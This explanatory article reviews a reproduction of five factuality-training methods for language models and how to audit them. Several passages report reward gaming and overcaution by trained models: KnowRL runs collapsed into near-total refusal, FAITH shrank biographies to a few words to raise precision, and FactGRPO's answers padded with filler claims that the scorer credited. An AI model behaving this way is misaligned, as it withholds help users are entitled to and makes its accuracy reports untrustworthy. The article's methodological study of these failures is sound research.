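The rebuilt FLAME model scored higher than the published one, but its gain over ordinary preference training was smaller, at 2.6 points compared with 5.6 in the original paper. It beat plain supervised training by only 0.3 points. Its low win rate may be partly due to substitutions for FLAME's reward models, which were never released, and its original judge, which has been retired.

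The FactAlign checkpoint that its developers released did beat its starting model by 2.7 points, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. The loss in the table comes from a smaller model that Amatya and colleagues trained without the general-purpose preference data in the original recipe. The FactAlign paper also reports a slight loss without that data, so the gain seems to depend on that data as well as the factual objective.

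Four of the five KnowRL runs collapsed into refusing at least 97% of training questions. Only the run that combined a supervised stage with the paper's learning rate avoided this. The released code uses a learning rate ten times as high. Before the fact-checker reads a response, the code also drops the marker that opens the model's reasoning, which cut the extracted facts from 11.8 to 5.3 per response. Fixing this error did not prevent the collapse, but the error is a good reason for developers to print and read exactly what the scorer receives.

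The FactGRPO run had 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and its reward barely changed. FAITH's PPO stage improved precision on two of four datasets. The trained model almost never refused, although FAITH's estimator had classified 17% to 56% of the questions in each dataset as unknown to the model.

### Compare with the untrained model

Published scores are a poor baseline, even for the same model. Chen and colleagues measured a precision of 25.9% on biographies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before training, while Amatya and colleagues measured 35.8%. In the FactAlign reproduction, identical weights scored about 19 points differently on a regenerated version of the LongFact questions. A developer therefore has to evaluate the original model again, with the same prompts, decoding settings, judge and search engine as the trained one.

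Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of five methods and tested the resulting models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, all 817 TruthfulQA questions, 495 requests for biographies and 253 other fact-seeking instructions, called Alpaca-Fact. GPT-4o graded the short answers, and VeriScore scored the long ones. Using several kinds of question is important because a model's score on one task does not necessarily predict its score on another, as Song and colleagues found when they introduced VeriScore.

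The table shows results for the 490 biographies in the comparison. The last two columns exclude claims that a language model judged irrelevant to the prompt. All figures except the claim counts are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, filtered | $F_1@20$, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 |
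| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 3.6 |

Only two improvements over the untrained model are statistically significant across the four datasets. One is FAITH's filtered precision, which is an artefact of extremely short answers. The other is FactGRPO's filtered $F_1@20$, which is 1.7 points higher. KnowRL is significantly worse than the untrained model on most of these measures.

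The original model with a better prompt is another useful baseline. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested methods that change how a model picks its words without retraining it. None of those that adjust word probabilities significantly improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the full TruthfulQA test, but asking the model to reason before answering raised its score from 61.1% to 73.0%. A prompt that asked for brief reasoning and a short answer did even better on 200 of the questions, so longer answers cannot explain the gain. Asking a Qwen model to reason first made almost no difference on TruthfulQA, although it helped on two other tests. If training teaches a model to reason before it answers, as Chen and colleagues' method does, a prompt alone might produce some of the improvement.

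### Compare with the supervised stage alone

Four of the five methods begin with their own supervised stage, and the fifth, FactAlign, starts from a model that has already been through one. Comparing the finished model only with the untrained one therefore attributes the supervised stage's effects, good or bad, to the reward.

In the common test, nearly all the changes came from supervised training. Reinforcement learning then changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points and precision and $F_1@K$ on long answers by less than three points, and none of these differences was significant. Almost all of FactGRPO's drop in accuracy on TruthfulQA, from 41.6% to 23.1%, also came before reinforcement learning, since the supervised model scored 23.6%.

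The supervised stage also accounts for FactGRPO's lead on biographies. Before relevance filtering, $F_1@20$ was 37.0 for the untrained model, 39.4 after the supervised stage and 38.3 after reinforcement learning. Training on the reward therefore did not add to the one gain that might be real.

FAITH's short answers also come from its supervised examples, which are the brief reference answers of question-answering datasets. Training on them cut the average biography from 274 words to 3, and PPO left it at 3. The reward model may have helped keep the answers short, because a prediction is labeled correct in its training data if the reference answer contains it, even when the prediction is incomplete.

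Amatya and colleagues conclude that the choice between online and offline training matters little, but their evidence is limited because neither kind of training changed the supervised models much.

### Check whether the reward rose

If a model's test score doesn't improve, a developer should check that training raised the reward before concluding that the reward is at fault. Amatya and colleagues scored each model's answers with its own method's reward and with the other methods' rewards. They excluded FAITH's answers, which were too short to compare.

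FLAME's answers scored slightly lower than the untrained model's on FLAME's reward, measured per thousand words. KnowRL's answers scored almost the same as the untrained model's on KnowRL's reward, and FactAlign's scored slightly higher on FactAlign's reward. FactGRPO's answers scored much higher on FactGRPO's reward, but only because every other model failed the format check and got −1. During the FactGRPO run, the average reward in successive blocks of 80 steps was 0.704, 0.704, 0.686, 0.741 and 0.718.

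Amatya and colleagues interpret the cross-scoring as evidence that the rewards favour length, format or brevity over accuracy. They found that KnowRL's reward does not suit long answers because its factual term looks up Wikipedia pages by title, and an open question supplies no title. The model also never writes the expected markers on such prompts, so only the term for a correct answer or a refusal still provides a signal. But for most of the methods, the same figures also suggest that these training runs hardly optimised their rewards. The common test is therefore better evidence that the methods are hard to reproduce at low cost than that their rewards fail when training works as intended.

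### Change the evidence and the extractor

A held-out metric should differ from the reward in how it extracts facts and in what it checks them against. VeriScore is too similar to FactGRPO's reward, which comes from a faster version of VeriScore. Chen and colleagues tested with the original version and call the result only partial evidence that the model did not overfit to one judge. The common test has the same weakness.

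Amatya and colleagues rechecked the claims in the biographies with the same verifier, but replaced the web search results with passages from the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about 20 points for every method that writes long answers, and from 35.1% to 14.0% for the untrained model. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, and almost no others.

FactGRPO and FLAME also moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was significant. This complicates the study's main finding that no method clearly beat the untrained model, since one method did improve precision on this measure. FactGRPO may have scored higher because its model writes more of the central facts that an encyclopedia records and fewer of the minor ones, but the scores cannot confirm this.

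The best source for checking a claim depends on its subject. *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (2024) tested Wikipedia, web search and PubMed, a database of medical research, on four fact-checking datasets. The sources performed about equally well overall, but Wikipedia was better for popular claims and PubMed for technical ones. An accuracy gain is more convincing when it appears with two sources than with one. FactAlign's released checkpoint, for example, gained 2.7 points when checked with web search and 3.1 with a Wikipedia index.

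Using a different extractor is just as important, but the common test did not include one. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster scorer, would be a poor choice because its developers built it to match VeriScore's output and judged it by how closely it did. FActScore's extractor would be more independent because it splits text into smaller facts and does not try to exclude unverifiable ones.

### Report counts, length and refusals

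FAITH has the highest precision in the biography table, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. But its answers contain 0.4 supported claims on average, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model, and a user who asked for a biography would get only a few words. This problem is visible in $F_1@20$ and would also be visible in a column for answer length.

FAITH's score also depends on how the scorer treats answers without any claims. Amatya and colleagues give them a precision of zero. FAITH scores 10.1% on Alpaca-Fact under this rule and 78.1% when such answers are excluded. These figures imply that only about 13% of its answers contained a claim. Developers should therefore state how they score answers without claims and report how many there are.

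For short questions, refusals play the same role:

| Model | SimpleQA: correct (%) | Declined (%) | Correct among attempted (%) | TruthfulQA: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 81.2 | 18.1 | 41.6 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 85.1 | 21.5 | 42.4 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 81.3 | 17.1 | 43.5 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 82.2 | 18.0 | 40.3 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 23.1 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 17.0 |

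FLAME's accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, while its overall accuracy slipped from 3.4% to 3.2%. Before training, the model attempted 188 of the 1,000 questions and got 34 right. After training, it attempted 149 and got 32 right. The model has not learned more answers. It gave 37 fewer wrong answers and two fewer right ones, which many users would welcome if the effect is real. But the standard error of the difference in accuracy on attempted questions is about four points, treating the two sets of attempts as independent, so the 3.4-point rise could easily be chance.

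FactGRPO, by contrast, attempted 398 more questions than the untrained model, getting 18 more right and 380 more wrong. It therefore looks better on overall accuracy but much worse on accuracy among attempted questions.

The released KnowRL checkpoint is the most extreme case. In the reproduction, which tested 500 questions, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, in line with the published gain. Accuracy rose because the model attempted far fewer questions. Refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, leaving only 35 attempted questions, and correct answers fell from nine to two.

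A model can score higher on truthfulness by answering more cautiously, even if it never refuses a question. When Sun strengthened a decoding method that subtracts a weaker model's preferences, the share of truthful answers rose from 84% to 93%, but the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, and fewer answers were both truthful and informative. Sun recommends reporting results separately for answers of matched length and for questions that neither model refused.

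### Filter out irrelevant claims

Amatya and colleagues found filler claims, which VeriScore credits like any others, in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information and then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factual precision. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model instead described the career of the well-known soprano Kiri Te Kanawa. Both answers come from a first run without the relevance term, but a second run with that term also produced filler. The reward rose with the number of filler claims in an answer, as expected from its formula.

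FactGRPO had filler in 36% of its biographies, at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for methods with long answers, so this is not evidence that the reward taught the model to write filler. A developer who wants to know whether training increased filler has to remove irrelevant claims from the answers of both the trained and untrained models and compare how much precision each loses. On biographies, the untrained model lost 6.8 points and FactGRPO lost 4.1. On Alpaca-Fact, the untrained model lost 12.7 points and FactGRPO lost 15.3.

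Human annotators agreed with 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. Developers of a relevance reward also have to allow for this error. Because of these wrong removals, the true losses are smaller than the measured ones, perhaps little more than half as large. Pham and colleagues' test for vacuous sentences, which gives the checker only the question as evidence, is easy to add. It would probably catch "Garden designers design and plan gardens", but not a statement of the wrong singer's birthplace.

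Reading a few dozen extracted claims can reveal other faults. In one answer, VeriScore extracted bare song titles as claims and marked them as supported. In another, it counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two facts.

### Have people check a sample

These scores all depend on the verifier, so the audit needs an estimate of how often the verifier is wrong. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 300 claims, 50 from the untrained model and 50 from each trained one. They saw the prompt, the claim in its context, the search results and, for biographies, passages from Wikipedia, but not the automatic labels. They judged only whether this evidence supported the claim, without using their own knowledge, so their labels don't establish whether the claim is true.

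The annotators agreed on whether the web supported a claim in 78% of cases. In those cases, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The other 35% of rejected claims did have support in its own search results.

VeriScore accepted 12.0 of the untrained model's 27.6 claims per biography, or 43%. If the audit's error rates held for all these claims, about 11.6 of the accepted claims and 5.5 of the rejected ones would be supported, bringing the total to 62%. The true figure could differ considerably, because the rates come from claims on which both annotators agreed, which are probably the easier ones, and the sample contains equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and of relevant and irrelevant ones.

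A constant bias would matter little when comparing two models, but training can change the bias. On the same figures, VeriScore detects about 68% of the claims that have support. If training leads the model to phrase the same facts more like a web page, and VeriScore then detects 80% of them, measured support would rise from 43% to 51% with no change in how many claims have support. Fifty claims per model are too few to detect such a shift, since percentages from a sample that small are uncertain by up to 14 points either way. A developer comparing two models would do better to divide all 300 labels between them and to use annotators who did not build either model.

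Clear instructions for annotators also matter. In the original VeriScore study, all three annotators agreed on 82% of the 50 claims they all labelled. In the reproduction, only two annotators had to agree, yet they did so less often. One of them revised some labels after a check found blanks and labels that broke the rules. Both annotators marked 24 of the 300 items as not being claims.

### Test the difference against chance

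Scoring the same answers twice gives different results. Two VeriScore runs extracted identical lists of claims from the same answer in fewer than half of cases. Many of these differences are probably harmless rewordings. In the *VeriFastScore* study, 23.7% of claims matched exactly, and 71.6% matched when paraphrases counted. But the scores also change between runs. When Amatya and colleagues evaluated one model twice on 64 prompts while checking FactAlign, its scores differed by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to +5.0. That interval includes the 2.7-point gain they had first measured for FactAlign's released checkpoint. They got a clear result only after scoring both models on the same 190 prompts in a single session.

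Comparing two models on the same questions removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. For right-or-wrong answers, *McNemar's test* uses only the questions on which the two models differ. In FactGRPO, reinforcement learning after the supervised stage changed 38 TruthfulQA answers from wrong to right and 42 from right to wrong, a split one would expect from chance. For scores such as precision, a *paired bootstrap* resamples the prompts at random with replacement thousands of times, recalculating the difference between the models each time to estimate how much it varies. Amatya and colleagues also apply Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study runs many tests, because some would otherwise appear significant by chance.

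Small tests can easily show large gains by chance. In Sun's study, asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer raised its TruthfulQA score by 12.0 points on 100 questions but only 3.1 on all 817. Even with all 817, Sun estimates that the test would reliably detect only differences of at least 4.8 points. The smallest detectable difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so reliably detecting a two-point gain would take about 4,700 questions. The gains of 0.8 points for FLAME and 1.9 for FactAlign on the same benchmark are therefore compatible with either no effect or a small real one.

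A significance test does not correct for a bad judge. Sun graded the same two sets of answers with three judge setups, and one learned method scored 1 point better, 3 points worse or 21 points worse than ordinary decoding, depending on the setup. The first two setups used the same judge model with different instructions. When Amatya and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with an open model as the judge, up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels changed. FactGRPO and FAITH still did far worse than the rest, but FLAME replaced FactAlign in first place. A sensible rule is to believe a difference only if it appears with two judges from different developers.

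The scoring formula can also determine whether a gain is significant. FactGRPO's gain of 1.7 points was significant when $K = 20$ claims counted as a complete biography. It was no longer significant at $K = 23$, the median number of claims after one more model was added to the pool. The untrained model's $F_1@K$ fell from 44.2 at $K = 5$ to 33.1 at $K = 29$ for identical answers. Developers should fix $K$ before they see any results.

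### Limits of the reproduction

Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once in the common test, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs. They also trained small sets of added weights (adapters) instead of the whole model, and they trained less than the original papers did, with FactGRPO getting about 11% of its published steps. Before evaluating FactGRPO, they predicted a gain far below the published one, and they present the result as a test of the reduced training, not of the method. If full training raises precision by 20 points, a benchmark with 490 biographies would easily show it, but nobody has yet run that test independently.

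The FLAME comparison has a further weakness. FLAME's supervised stage is meant to train the model on its own answers to factual questions, so that it does not learn to state things it did not learn in pretraining. In the common test, those answers came from the much larger Llama 2 70B, which could have caused the problem this stage is designed to avoid.

All models also received only the question as their prompt. FactGRPO's model used its trained format in 83% of biographies but in less than 1% of TruthfulQA answers. It may have done poorly on TruthfulQA partly because the conditions differed from those it was trained in. Doing worse under different conditions is still a weakness in a general assistant, but it is a different problem from having learned false facts.

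Amatya and colleagues contacted all five groups about the discrepancies, but only the FAITH group had replied when they wrote the preprint. It supplied data for a final correction step that the reproduction had left out, and confirmed that the matching configuration for Llama 3 was lost. None of the five groups appears to have responded publicly. The most useful response would be to run FactGRPO at full length with several random seeds, then score the resulting models and the supervised-stage model with an extractor and evidence source that FactGRPO's reward never used.
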